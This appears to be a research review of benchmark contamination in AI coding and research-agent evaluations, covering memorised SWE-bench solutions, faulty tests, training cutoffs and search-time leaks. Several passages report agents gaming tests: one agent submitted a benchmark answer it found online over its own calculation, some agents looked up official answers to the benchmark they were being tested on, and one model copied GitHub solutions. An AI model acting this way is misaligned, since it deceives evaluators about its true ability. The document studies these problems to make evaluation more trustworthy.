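A distance of 0 also does not prove copying, because the measure ignores settings and details of the code. If two people independently chose a popular design, their methods would get the same description. The 45.3% would be easier to interpret alongside the share of new human methods that match an earlier one. The study still undermines the claim that beating a published score shows an agent has invented something. Weather forecasting is a partial exception, since the best agent's method in that task differed from every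 human one in at least three modules.

### How much contamination adds to a score

If a model has seen a share *c* of the tasks, and its success rate is *a* on those and *b* on the rest, its observed score is

$$s = c\,a + (1-c)\,b.$$

With *c* = 0.25, *a* = 0.95 and *b* = 0.70, the score is 0.2375 + 0.525 = 0.7625. Contamination has raised it from 70% to about 76%, enough to rank above an uncontaminated agent that scores 75%. The increase is *c*(*a* − *b*), so weaker agents gain more. An agent with *b* = 0.20 would rise to 39%, almost double its true score.

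The formula assumes that, without contamination, the model would have had the same success rate *b* on the contaminated tasks. If those tasks are famous because they are simple, the formula overstates the inflation. An agent may also copy an answer it could have found unaided. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that copied solutions from the code-hosting site GitHub on 351 of the programming tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, the model still solved 237 of them, so about a third of the successes had depended on copying.

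Near-copies cause the opposite error, in which contamination goes undetected. In the MuSR experiment, accuracy rose as much on the half that the training had not covered as on the half that it had. Evaluators who compared the two halves would have found no gap and might have concluded that there was no contamination, although both scores overstated the original model's reasoning by about 20 points.

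### Searching the training data

Developers can search their training data for a benchmark's text, commonly by flagging any document that shares a run of 13 words with a test item. Spiesberger and colleagues applied several developers' published filters to the near-copies they had found. No single filter removed more than 6.5% of them, and together the filters removed 11% for Codeforces and 0.6% for MBPP.

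Contamination checks can miss even exact copies. Olmo 3's training data contained at least 49.5% of the ZebraLogic test, on which its developers had reported scores, though they have since fixed this. Spiesberger and colleagues found more contamination by searching for text with similar meaning and having a language model check the closest matches, but the model still missed 30% of one type of near-copy. Outsiders cannot search training data that a developer keeps private.

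Benchmark designers can make contamination easier to detect by planting a canary string in their files, a unique sequence of characters that should appear nowhere else. Developers can discard any document that contains the string, and outsiders can test whether a model can complete it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommends filtering strictly for these strings and password-protecting published files.

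A marker protects only the copies that include it. Someone who discusses a task on a forum will probably leave the marker out, and designers cannot add one to a solution that was public before the benchmark existed. A model that completes the marker has trained on a file that contained it, but may not have learned any of the answers.

### Testing what the model remembers

Outsiders can also give the model part of a task or solution and ask for the rest. Much of this research is on SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks come from problems that people reported and fixed in 12 public Python projects. The agent gets the report and the code from before the fix. Hidden tests then check whether the problem is gone and everything else still works.

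Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025), in *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, gave eight models the lines of code just before each fix and asked them to continue. OpenAI's o3-mini had the lowest rate, reproducing at least one changed passage exactly on 11.7% of tasks, and Claude 4 Opus had the highest, at 31.6%. Some matches could be chance, because many fixes are short and predictable.

In a second test, Liang and colleagues deleted whole functions from a file and asked models to rewrite them. On SWE-bench Verified, 34.9% of the five-token sequences in Claude 4 Opus's versions matched the original code, compared with 18.2% on mostly newer problems from the same projects. General familiarity with a project should help with both sets, so the gap suggests that the model remembered the older solutions.

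Liang and colleagues also asked models to name the faulty file from the problem report alone. OpenAI's o3 was right on 76% of SWE-bench Verified tasks, while no model was right on more than 53% of tasks from other popular projects. But 27% of the reports mention the file. With those reports excluded, o3 was still right 70% of the time. A programmer who knows the project could also often guess the file.

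Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan (2025), in *Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?*, ran a similar test with two Claude models and emphasised a larger gap. Claude 3.5 Sonnet named every file that needed changing on 65% of SWE-bench Verified tasks and 12% of tasks from BeetleBox, a collection of bugs from other projects. That gap probably overstates the effect of memory, because naming every file is harder when a fix involves several. The model named at least one correct file on 73% of SWE-bench Verified tasks and 43% of BeetleBox tasks.

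*Cross-Context Verification* (2026) proposes repeating a task in separate sessions, since a memorised answer should come out the same each time, but an obvious one-line fix would too. *SWE Atlas* (2026) compared agents' successful code changes with the original ones and found them too different to have been recalled word for word. It acknowledges that this does not rule out contamination. A model could have memorised the idea of a fix and expressed it in different code.

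### Altered tasks and newer tasks

If a model relies on its memory of a task, changing how the task looks should lower its score even when the difficulty stays the same. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, altered SWE-bench Verified in four ways. They reworded the problem reports, renamed the projects' files and functions (QuerySet might become LedgerSuite), reordered the code within files and rewrote code near the fault. Tests confirmed that the reordered and rewritten programs still worked and still had the original fault.

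| Model and tasks | Original | Altered |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, SWE-bench Verified | 44.6% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, SWE-bench Verified | 46.8% | 35.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, SWE-bench Verified | 72.8% | 66.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the 300 tasks with the most signs of leakage | 56.7% | 42.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, 110 tasks newer than the model | 17.3% | 17.3% |

Rewording the reports lowered scores by at most 2 points, while renaming alone lowered them by 6.0 to 7.4 points. One agent took 37 steps to fix a fault in the web framework Django before the alterations and 217 steps after them, although it ended with the same fix.

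Chen and colleagues infer from the newer tasks that the alterations do not make problems harder. This evidence is weak, because 17.3% of 110 is only 19 tasks. The same proportional loss as on SWE-bench Verified would have been four or five tasks, a difference that chance could hide.

Renaming also makes legitimate knowledge harder to use. A developer who has used Django for years but has never seen the benchmark would work more slowly if every familiar name changed. The fall of 6 to 14 points therefore reflects some loss of ordinary expertise as well as the loss of remembered tasks.

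Evaluators can compare scores on old and new tasks without altering them, but the new tasks may be harder. GPT-5.4-mini scored 29.5 points lower on the newer tasks than on SWE-bench Verified, while altering the tasks lowered its score by only 11.2 points. Much of the gap between old and new tasks is therefore probably due to difficulty, unless the model still relied heavily on memorization in the altered tasks.

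### Faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024. Three software engineers had reviewed each of 1,699 tasks from the original SWE-bench, and 500 were kept. By February 2026, progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the previous six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether limits in the models or problems with the tasks explained the slowdown.

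It audited 138 tasks that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs, with at least six engineers reviewing each. In 59.4% of them, they found serious faults in the tests or the description:

- In 35.5%, the tests demanded a particular implementation. One test imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appeared nowhere in the task, so a working fix with any other name failed.
- In 18.8%, the tests covered behaviour that the description left out. One task described a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests came from a change that had fixed three.
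- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

The 59.4% applies only to tasks that were difficult for o3, which are more likely to be faulty than tasks it could solve. It amounts to 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark, which is already above the 5–10% error rate that Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* gives as the group's earlier estimate. If those 82 tasks were impossible to pass without inside knowledge, an agent without it could score at most 83.6%, and the best models scored only slightly below that.

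Tests can also be too lenient. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues wrote stricter tests and applied them to 11,041 solutions that had passed the original tests, all from the 30 leading agents. The new tests rejected 19.8% of these solutions. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, moving it from first place to fifth. Some of the rejected solutions may be correct, since stricter tests can include unreasonable requirements.

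Tests that are too strict or too lenient are not evidence of contamination. Strict tests lower the scores of agents that do not cheat, and lenient tests raise scores whether or not a model has seen the tasks.

### Evidence that models had seen the solutions

OpenAI's evidence for contamination came from a separate experiment. OpenAI gave GPT-5 the description, solution and tests for each task and had it question three other models for up to 15 turns, adjusting its approach as it went. A model judge rated how much new information about the task each reply contained. For the most serious cases, a second judge checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much to the model it was questioning, and people reviewed the examples that OpenAI published.

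All three models reproduced details of some tasks or solutions, but the published examples are not equally strong:

- Gemini 3 Flash received only a task's identification number and an instruction to recite the task and its solution. It reproduced the gist of the description and the exact change, including the line numbers. This is very hard to explain without memory of the solution.
- GPT-5.2 received a fragment about avoiding a database query when a username is missing, and produced the lines that fixed it. Part of that fix follows from the hint.
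- Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment and the code below it word for word. Those lines were in the project before the fix, which simply deleted them, so any agent could have read them during the test.

OpenAI does not report what percentage of tasks were affected, so its experiment gives no value for *c*. Chen and colleagues had human experts reveal each task gradually and judge what the models added. They found signs of recall on more than 65% of tasks for every model, but this includes tasks where the model named only the right file or function. Models recalled the actual solution or tests on more than 18% of tasks.

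Faulty tests can also expose contamination. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required an `edit_only` parameter that the task description did not specify. The model's reasoning included the detail that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1. The code in the task dated from when that version was still in development. General knowledge of Django is legitimate, but a developer at the time could not have read about a feature that did not yet exist.

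OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores. According to *SWE Atlas*, Anthropic screened the benchmark for signs of memorisation when it released Claude Opus 4.7 and excluded the affected tasks from its headline results. Excluding tasks removes only the contamination that the screening detects, and the remaining tasks may be harder or easier than the full set.

### From SWE-bench Verified to SWE-bench Pro

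OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. Its public part has 731 longer tasks from 11 projects in several programming languages. OpenAI had found fewer and milder cases of recall when it questioned models about SWE-bench Pro, and no model had produced a complete solution word for word.

The leading models' scores on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, starting before OpenAI's recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the audit that followed. An automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks, which AI agents and human engineers then reviewed separately. The agents' review, in which a researcher made the final judgement, found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark), and the engineers found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

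This audit looked for faulty tasks and does not show that contamination caused the rise in scores, but it raises a question about the best agent's 80.3%. By the engineers' count, lenient tests were the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks. Another 24.7% had misleading or incomplete descriptions or tests that were too strict. An agent that failed all of that 24.7% would score at most about 75%. The best agent scored higher, so either it passed some of those tasks by a lucky guess, from memory or by finding the solution online, or the engineers were too severe.

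Dan and colleagues then repaired the benchmark, removing 89 tasks and correcting 391. Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours checking suspected faults. When an engineer rewrote a task's description because of a suspected fault, a second engineer had to solve the task from the new text alone. In one task, a program had to list a Mac's applications. The tests required the name "Sample", but the description led agents to write "Sample.app". Every agent failed until the description mentioned removing the ".app" ending.

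Dan and colleagues examined 27 tasks with repaired descriptions. Every agent had failed 18 of them before the repair, and all the leading agents now solve 15 of those 18. This is good evidence that faulty descriptions caused the failures. It is also some evidence against contamination on those tasks, because a model that remembered the original solution could have supplied the missing detail, as GPT-5.2 did with `edit_only`.

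On the 642 tasks that remain, Claude Opus 5 scores 99.4% with no access to the internet. All the original solutions were public before the models came out, and Dan and colleagues acknowledge that blocking the internet does nothing about memorisation in training. The inflation formula limits how much memory could explain. Even if the model solved every contaminated task, its success rate on the others must be at least

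$$b \ge \frac{s-c}{1-c}.$$

If a quarter of the tasks were contaminated, Opus 5 must have solved at least 99.2% of the others, and if 90% were, at least 94%. A much weaker agent could have matched this result through memorization only if it had seen almost every solution. Because the code is public and comes from 11 well-known projects, nobody outside the model's developer can rule that out.

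## When a training cutoff protects a benchmark

Benchmark designers can guard against memorised solutions by choosing tasks newer than the model's training cutoff. Suppose the water authority publishes the eleventh year of river readings in March 2026, and the model's developer states a cutoff of January 2026. The model can't have memorised the readings, provided that:

1. the stated cutoff is accurate;
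2. the readings were not public in any form before that date;
3. later stages of training added nothing newer;
4. the agent cannot look the readings up during the test.

If all four assumptions hold, a good forecast reflects more than memory of the answer, even if the eleventh year is easier or harder to forecast than earlier ones. Evaluators who attribute a lower score on new tasks to the loss of memorised answers must also assume that the new tasks are as hard as the old ones.

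### Stated and effective cutoffs

*Dated Data* (2024) distinguishes a model's reported cutoff, which its developer announces, from its effective cutoff, the date up to which its knowledge of a particular source, such as a tax code, is current. The two often differed greatly, partly because new collections of web pages contain a lot of old text and partly because the removal of duplicates was imperfect.

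A stated training cutoff may not protect a benchmark if the model was trained on later material. An effective cutoff earlier than the stated one does no harm, because the model's training data is less recent than evaluators assumed. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) asked models 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025, such as the date of an actor's death. A model judge scored each answer from 0 to 2 for agreement with the correct one, and an algorithm looked for dates after which the scores fell.

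| Model | Stated cutoff | Dates at which scores fell |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | September 2021 | September 2021, April 2022 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2023 |
| Grok-4 | November 2024 | November 2024, January 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | February 2023, December 2024 |

For nearly all the models with a stated cutoff, the last drop in score came in or before the stated month. The exceptions were GPT-3.5 Turbo (seven months after its stated cutoff), Grok-4 (two months after) and Grok-3 (one month after). Some models' scores also dropped in stages. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25 for events up to February 2023, 0.93 for events in the next 22 months and 0.05 for events after that.

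This is mildly reassuring, but the test can miss what a model learned from later material. Claude Sonnet 4 declined to answer 95% of the questions about events after December 2024, and a model trained to decline such questions may have learned more than its answers show. The questions also concern stories that ten news outlets covered on average. Even if a model's training data lacks those stories, it could include a particular research paper. Asking a model for its cutoff doesn't help either. GPT-OSS-120B gave September 2021, almost three years before the date its developer states.

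Anthropic publishes two dates for each model. For Claude Opus 4.5, the "reliable knowledge cutoff" is May 2025, but the training data continues to August 2025. *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for tools that check citations, lists the reliable knowledge cutoff for Claude models. That date is sensible for judging what a model knows well, but evaluators need the later one to rule out contamination. Other developers, including DeepSeek and the makers of Qwen, give no cutoff in any of the sources examined for *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on AI-written code.

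### Training after the cutoff

Developers first train a model on a large collection of text (pre-training), then train it further to follow instructions and solve problems (post-training). A single stated cutoff date may cover only pre-training. *Beyond Passing Tests* gives the example of Nemotron 3 Ultra, whose pre-training data ends in September 2025 and whose post-training data ends in May 2026. A task from January 2026 would look safe by the pre-training date, but the model could have seen it in post-training.

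OpenAI's documentation page for GPT-5 gives one cutoff, 30 September 2024. The only version listed is dated 7 August 2025, more than ten months later, and the page does not specify whether the cutoff covers post-training.

A stricter rule avoids this uncertainty by allowing only tasks whose solutions became public after the model's release. Pęzik and colleagues note that the release date is a firm limit for models that anyone can download, but less reliable for models available only through a developer's service. The rule also leaves far fewer tasks to choose from.

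### ResearchGym

Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026), in *ResearchGym*, tested whether agents could improve on recent AI research that their models should not have seen. They started with 1,387 papers that had won recognition at major conferences in 2025. A language model extracted details such as computing needs and the availability of code, and filters based on these reduced the list to 90. People then chose five papers, which yielded five tasks:

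- teach an image classifier new categories without making it forget the old ones (continual learning);
- divide materials-science text into tokens without breaking up chemical names;
- match images with text when the queries look unlike the training data;
- explain which parts of a time series led to a model's prediction;
- train a reinforcement-learning agent partly on generated experience.

For each task, Garikaparthi and colleagues removed the paper's own method from its code but kept the data, the scoring scripts and the earlier methods used as baselines. The tasks have 39 sub-tasks in total, usually different datasets or settings, and each task has one primary sub-task that the agent should attempt first. To check the setup, the team put the original methods back and reproduced the published scores with small deviations. The published score is a soft upper bound, meaning that an agent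 can exceed it.

An agent built on GPT-5 attempted each task three times, with 12 hours and $10 of model fees per run. It beat the strongest baseline in 1 of the 15 runs and completed 26.5% of the sub-tasks on average. Extending the best run on each task by another 12 hours and $10 did not improve the results. The agents tended to keep adjusting their first idea. In more than 20 runs of the continual-learning task, every method used the same basic approach. The agents also lost track of their experiments. In one run, Claude Code checked a log file at least six times in the eight hours after the file had stopped updating, and each time assumed that training was still running.

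The one successful run was on time series, where it also surpassed the paper's own solution, though not on both of the main measures:

| Method | First measure | Second measure |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 agent, best run | 0.589 | 0.525 |
| Strongest baseline | 0.448 | 0.573 |
| Paper's method | 0.463 | 0.602 |

The agent scored 27% higher than the paper on the first measure and 13% lower on the second, where it also scored below the baseline. The average ratio of the agent's scores to the paper's is 1.07, which is the basis for calling the run a success, although the run completed only one in seven of the task's sub-tasks.

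Garikaparthi and colleagues normalise scores by dividing the agent's score by the published one, which can make a poor result look good. In continual learning, the agent's best accuracy was 80.42%, or 0.91 of the published 88.01%. But the strongest baseline already reached 86.75%. On a scale where 0 stands for that baseline and 1 for the published result, the agent's score is

$$\frac{80.42 - 86.75}{88.01 - 86.75} = -5.0.$$

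The agent did worse than the methods the researchers had set out to improve, although a ratio of 0.91 makes it look as if it nearly matched the researchers.

### Five papers and three cutoffs

Garikaparthi and colleagues chose the papers with GPT-5's cutoff in mind, but they also ran Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI's *GPT-5.2* gives a cutoff of 31 August 2025 for the standard version of that model, and the Codex version may share it. Comparing these dates with each paper's first preprint shows which tasks the cutoffs protect:

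| Task | First preprint | GPT-5 (cutoff 30 September 2024) | Claude Opus 4.5 (reliable to May 2025, data to August 2025) | GPT-5.2 (cutoff 31 August 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images and text | 21 October 2024 | Clean by 21 days | Exposed | Exposed |
| Reinforcement learning | 23 October 2024 | Clean by 23 days | Exposed | Exposed |
| Continual learning | 22 January 2025 | Clean by almost 4 months | Exposed | Exposed |
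| Time series | 5 June 2025 | Clean by 8 months | Possibly exposed | Exposed |
| Materials text | 9 June 2025 | Clean by 8 months | Possibly exposed | Exposed |

A task is "exposed" for a model if its solution was public before the model's training cutoff, so the training data could include it. The time-series task is clean for GPT-5 by its stated cutoff, exposed for GPT-5.2 and uncertain for Opus 4.5. Whether a benchmark is contaminated therefore depends on which model is being tested.

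The papers may have been public even before their preprint dates. The first three in the table appeared at ICLR, which posts anonymous submissions online for open review months before the conference. The continual-learning paper was therefore probably public in the autumn of 2024, which would shrink its margin after the training cutoff from months to weeks. None of the five tasks meets the stricter rule for GPT-5, because all the papers were public before the model's release in August 2025. The dates support only the claim that GPT-5 had probably not seen the papers, although Garikaparthi and colleagues write that their selection ensures the models have not seen them.

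The evidence against contamination is strongest for the run that succeeded. The paper used in that run came out eight months after the model's training cutoff, and Garikaparthi and colleagues found that the agent had devised a different method from the one they withheld. The agent is therefore unlikely to have succeeded by remembering the paper.

They also tested how much a leaked idea would have helped by giving the GPT-5 agent a short description of each paper's central idea, without code or settings, and running it once per task. It still beat none of the baselines. Its average normalised score was 0.53, compared with 0.39 for the ordinary runs, and most of the difference came from the materials task. On the reinforcement-learning task, the agent used the hint to write a suitable plan, but its program never generated any experience to train on. This agent's main problem was carrying out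 ideas, so remembering one would have helped it little, though a more capable agent could gain much more.

GPT-5.2-Codex averaged 0.62 and Opus 4.5 averaged 0.24, with one run per task. GPT-5.2-Codex also used a different scaffold and had twice the time and money of a GPT-5 run, so its higher score should not be attributed to exposure. Opus 4.5, which could have seen at least three of the papers, produced no valid result on three of the tasks.

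A training cutoff also doesn't stop an agent from finding a paper online. ResearchGym's agents could search the web, but Garikaparthi and colleagues blocked 160 addresses connected with the five papers and limited search results by date. Their main text gives the date limit as October 2024, but their appendix gives it as 31 December 2024. If the later date is correct, two of the preprints fall within the permitted period, and only the blocked addresses keep the agent from finding them.

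Evaluators can also ask a model whether it recognises a paper. *IdeaScientist* (2026), which tests systems for generating research ideas, used papers from after 1 January 2026 as targets. Its researchers asked five models about ten papers each, and none of the models recognised any. Zero out of 50 is still compatible with a recognition rate of up to about 6%, since

$$(1 - 0.058)^{50} \approx 0.05.$$

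A model could also have learned a paper's method without remembering its title, as *IdeaScientist* acknowledges.

### Dated and renewed tasks

LiveCodeBench, an early date-tagged benchmark, records when each programming problem was released, so evaluators can test a model only on problems released after its training cutoff. METR applied the same principle when it started its NanoGPT agents from a record newer than most of the models' cutoffs. *HALLMARK* applies it to citations, which it divides into three groups: before 2023, 2023 to 2024, and after 2024.

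Dates alone can't show what a model knows, so some designers also test its knowledge directly. *FutureBench* (2026) examines how models handle documents that conflict with what they learned in training. It has 1,827 questions about events up to April 2024 and 1,802 about events from November 2024 onwards, which its designers added in two batches. They first ask a model each question without any documents to find out what it already knows. The six-month gap between the two periods also excludes borderline cases.

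Other benchmarks collect new tasks continuously. *Outrunning LLM Cutoffs* (Huang, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) introduced Live-kBench, in which agents repair crashes in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Every week a program gathers newly discovered crashes from Syzbot, a public service that searches for them automatically, and keeps those it can reproduce. The agent receives a crash report, the code and a tool for testing its repair. The grader then runs the repaired kernel 25 times to see whether it still crashes.

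A repair can stop a crash by skipping the faulty code without fixing the real problem. Huang and colleagues therefore also use a model judge to check whether the repair has the same structure and logic as the developers' own. A valid repair can differ from the developers' version, so the true share of valid repairs lies between the share that stop the crash and the share the judge accepts. The first release has 534 bugs, reported between April 2024 and December 2025.

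In *LiveAgentBench*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2026) describe a similar process for everyday tasks. They collect questions that people ask on social media and rewrite them so that each has one fixed answer. Two people answer each question independently, and a third settles any disagreement. People succeeded on 69.25% of the 374 tasks in the first release, while the best product, Manus, succeeded on 35.29%.

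### When scores fall on newer tasks

Huang and colleagues split the Live-kBench results for Gemini 3 Pro at the model's stated cutoff of January 2025:

| Result over ten attempts | Bugs fixed by the cutoff | Bugs fixed later |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of crashes stopped | 77.8% | 72.9% |
| Average share of repairs that match the developers' | 16.7% | 13.6% |
| Bugs with at least one matching repair | 33.0% | 26.3% |

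They report that agents do up to 25% better on the older bugs. The 25% is a relative difference from the last row of the table, where the absolute difference is 6.8 percentage points.

Memorisation would produce this pattern. A model that remembers a repair should reproduce the developers' version, and repairs that matched that version fell proportionally more than repairs that stopped the crash. The newer bugs also don't look harder. Most of the older bugs come from parts of the kernel that also appear among the newer ones, and repairs of one to five lines were slightly more common among the newer bugs (47% compared with 42%).

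However, the sample is too small to rule out chance as the explanation for the whole difference. The percentages correspond to 72 of 218 older bugs and 83 of 316 newer ones, which gives a 95% interval for the difference of roughly −1 to 15 points.

The split is also imprecise. Kernel developers usually discuss repairs on public mailing lists before adopting them, so a model could have seen an early version of a repair that the table counts as new. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed a similar gap, but Huang and colleagues used January 2025 as its cutoff, while Anthropic lists its training data as continuing to July 2025. Six months of bugs counted as new may therefore have been in its training data, which would make the measured gap smaller than the real one.

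Evaluators can estimate the effect of difficulty with a second model whose training ended before either set of tasks appeared. Suppose a recent model scores 70% on old tasks and 55% on new ones, while an older model that could have seen neither set scores 40% and 32%. The estimated effect of memory is

$$(70 - 55) - (40 - 32) = 7 \text{ points}.$$

The older model's drop of 8 points can only be due to difficulty or chance. Subtracting it from the other model's drop assumes that harder tasks lower both models' scores by the same number of points, which is doubtful when one model is so much stronger.

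*FIRE-Bench* (2026), which tests whether agents can rediscover published scientific findings, instead compares old and new tasks of similar difficulty. Its 40 tasks show no consistent advantage for older ones:

| Difficulty | o4-mini: before cutoff | o4-mini: after cutoff | GPT-5: before cutoff | GPT-5: after cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 64.6 | 42.1 | 61.8 | 61.6 |
| Medium | 28.7 | 33.7 | 38.6 | 31.7 |
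| Hard | 12.2 | 20.1 | 18.2 | 22.5 |

Older tasks scored higher in three of the six comparisons and lower in the other three. With so few tasks in each group, a moderate effect of memory could easily go unnoticed.

Larger collections have also shown no sudden drop in scores. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) found no consistent fall in scores on recent exams. *InteractBench* (2026), which uses programming-contest problems, found that scores changed only gradually by release year in six model configurations. But each point on its curves averages all the problems from a given year onwards, which would make a sudden fall look more gradual. Steady scores also can't rule out contamination, because newer tasks may be easier, making up for the points a model loses when it has no remembered answers to use.

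### The cost of keeping tasks new

A renewed benchmark protects against memorisation only until a model with more recent training data arrives. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 have training data up to August 2025, and Anthropic gives January 2026 as the cutoff for Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. In Live-kBench's first release, only the bugs from the last four months it covers were fixed after Opus 4.6's cutoff, and none were fixed after Opus 4.7's.

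According to *Beyond Passing Tests*, Anthropic's current models in October 2026 had a stated training cutoff of June 2026. Clean tasks for them can come only from the months since then. *FutureBench* appeared in November 2026, but its newest questions are about events in April 2026, before that cutoff. NatureBench's papers, which date from 2022 to 2025, also predate it.

Differences in cutoffs can also distort a ranking. On the first release of Live-kBench, with the same spending limit per bug, Claude Opus 4.5 stopped 74.2% of the crashes and Gemini 3 Pro stopped 70.2%. Claude's training data extends seven months further, so it could include more of the fixes. A fairer comparison would use only the bugs fixed after August 2025, but that would leave a much smaller sample.

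Scores from different months are not directly comparable. If one agent scores 60% on the March tasks and another scores 65% on the June tasks, the June tasks may be easier. Evaluators have to run both agents on the same batch, or at least run a few agents on both batches to link the two scales, as Dong and colleagues did with the old and new halves of ALE-Bench. Rerunning agents is expensive. Huang and colleagues set a limit of $5.60 per bug, so one attempt at all 534 bugs could cost nearly $3,000 per model.

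The human reference may need replacing too. In Live-kBench, each new bug comes with the developers' repair, and in ResearchGym each new paper would include a published score, so neither benchmark requires recruiting people to set a reference. ResearchGym still needs people to remove the original method from the code. Garikaparthi and colleagues tried using language-model agents for this, but the agents did it poorly.

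When a benchmark with an expert baseline replaces its tasks, people have to attempt the new ones too. The 69.25% human score in *LiveAgentBench* applies only to its first 374 tasks, and people might do better or worse on the next batch. New attempts are much more expensive when the tasks are longer. At TasteVal's average cost per expert attempt, a new baseline for eight replacement tasks would cost about $220,000, even if each of its 24 experts made only one attempt.

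## Closed networks, private tasks and unsolved problems

A recent task protects against memorised answers, but an agent with web access can still look the answer up. Researchers call this search-time contamination.

### Agents that find the benchmark online

Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) first described the problem in *Search-Time Data Contamination*. They tested three research agents from the search company Perplexity on three sets of questions, including Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), which has 2,500 expert-written questions. They checked the agents' logs for copies of the questions retrieved from Hugging Face, a site where researchers share models and data. On HLE, each agent retrieved such a copy for about 3.4% of the questions. In one log, the agent noted that the listed answer differed from its own calculation and submitted the listed one.

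The rate depends heavily on the search tool. Han and colleagues also tried agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page, perhaps because their tools couldn't read the site's dataset previews.

Agents have also searched for the benchmark they were being tested on. For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) ran agents 21,730 times on nine benchmarks and used a language model to examine some of the logs. Their main log analysis covered 1,634 runs on three benchmarks. On one of these, a set of web-browsing tasks called AssistantBench, they found eight cases in which an agent had obtained the official answer from Hugging Face or a research paper. These eight cases don't give a rate for all 21,730 runs, because most of those runs were on other benchmarks and many had no such check.

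The log analysis also found a leak in a scaffold for the customer-service benchmark TAU-bench. The scaffold's worked examples included some of the benchmark's own tasks, so every agent that used it had seen those tasks without needing the web. Kapoor and colleagues discarded the results obtained with that scaffold.

### Three levels of exposure

Finding a page about a benchmark is not the same as finding the answer. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, distinguish three levels and detect each in a different way:

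- **Benchmark metadata.** A search returns an address that points to the benchmark or to a site with exam questions. A program compares each address with a list of patterns, such as the benchmark's name or the flashcard site Quizlet.
- **Question context.** The agent opens a page that contains the question's wording or source passage, but not the answer. A program finds the longest stretch of text that the page shares with the question and divides its length by the length of the question.
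- **Explicit answer.** The page contains both the question and its answer. A model judge, DeepSeek V4 Pro, looks for a long word-for-word match with the correct answer beside it. A similar question about a patient of a different age doesn't count.

Human checks suggest that the judge rarely detects an explicit answer where there is none. About 95% of the explicit answers it detected on one benchmark were real, as were all of those it detected in a sample of 160 questions from another. It missed about a sixth of the explicit answers in that sample, so the counts are probably a little low.

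The metadata check is much cruder. Its patterns include ordinary words such as "test" and "question", which could easily appear in the address of a page about blood tests. An address in the search results also does not show that the agent was looking for the benchmark.

Wang and colleagues ran most of their experiments on Tongyi Deep Research, an openly available agent whose searches and reasoning are fully visible. They used six medical benchmarks with 6,803 questions in total. HLE-149 is a checked set of biology and chemistry questions from HLE.

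| Benchmark | Questions | Share with explicit answer found | Accuracy on those questions | Accuracy on all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 1,273 | 2.7% | 97.1% | 91.3% |
| MMLU (medical) | 544 | 7.7% | 97.6% | 94.9% |
| MedMCQA | 2,089 | 24.3% | 94.9% | 87.3% |
| MedXpertQA | 2,450 | 0.9% | 73.9% | 40.6% |
| HLE-149 | 149 | 2.0% | 100% | 24.8% |
| Medbullets | 298 | 3.0% | 88.9% | 76.2% |

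MedMCQA, drawn from Indian medical entrance exams, is the most exposed because exam-preparation sites have widely copied its questions. Newer benchmarks have leaked too. One source of the MedXpertQA leaks was a research paper that reproduced some of the questions.

Wang and colleagues write that accuracy exceeds 95% once the agent has retrieved the answer, however hard the questions are. Their counts support this for only three of the six benchmarks. On MedXpertQA, the agent got 17 of 23 questions right. Websites sometimes list the options in a different order, which can mislead an agent that copies the letter of the correct option.

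Retrieving an answer still has a large effect. On MedQA, the agent's provisional answer was right in 8% of cases just before the agent found the explicit answer and in 90% just after. Part of this jump comes from the scoring, which counts an agent as wrong if it has not yet proposed an answer.

Frequent exposure to benchmark answers doesn't always raise scores much. Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions. It answered 99 correctly with web search and 97 without it.

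### Why clean questions are a poor comparison

Wang and colleagues report that contamination inflates scores by up to 4%. That figure matches the gap on HLE-149, where the agent scored 24.8% on all 149 questions and 20.8% on the 77 for which no search had returned a suspicious address. To attribute the gap to contamination, they assume that the two groups of questions are equally difficult.

There is good reason to doubt that contaminated and clean questions are equally hard. An agent searches longer when a question is hard, which gives it more chances to come across the benchmark, so contaminated questions could be harder. They could also be easier, since people may be more likely to repost well-known questions. On MedMCQA, the agent scored 86.1% on questions with suspicious addresses and 90.2% on those without. If contamination caused this difference, it would have made the agent less accurate.

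The 4% gap is also hard to explain by leaked answers alone. The agent found an explicit answer to only three of the HLE-149 questions. Even if it had got all three wrong without the leaks, its score would have fallen only from 37 to 34 out of 149, or 2 percentage points. Unless the judge missed several leaks, the rest of the gap must come from weaker clues, differences in difficulty or chance.

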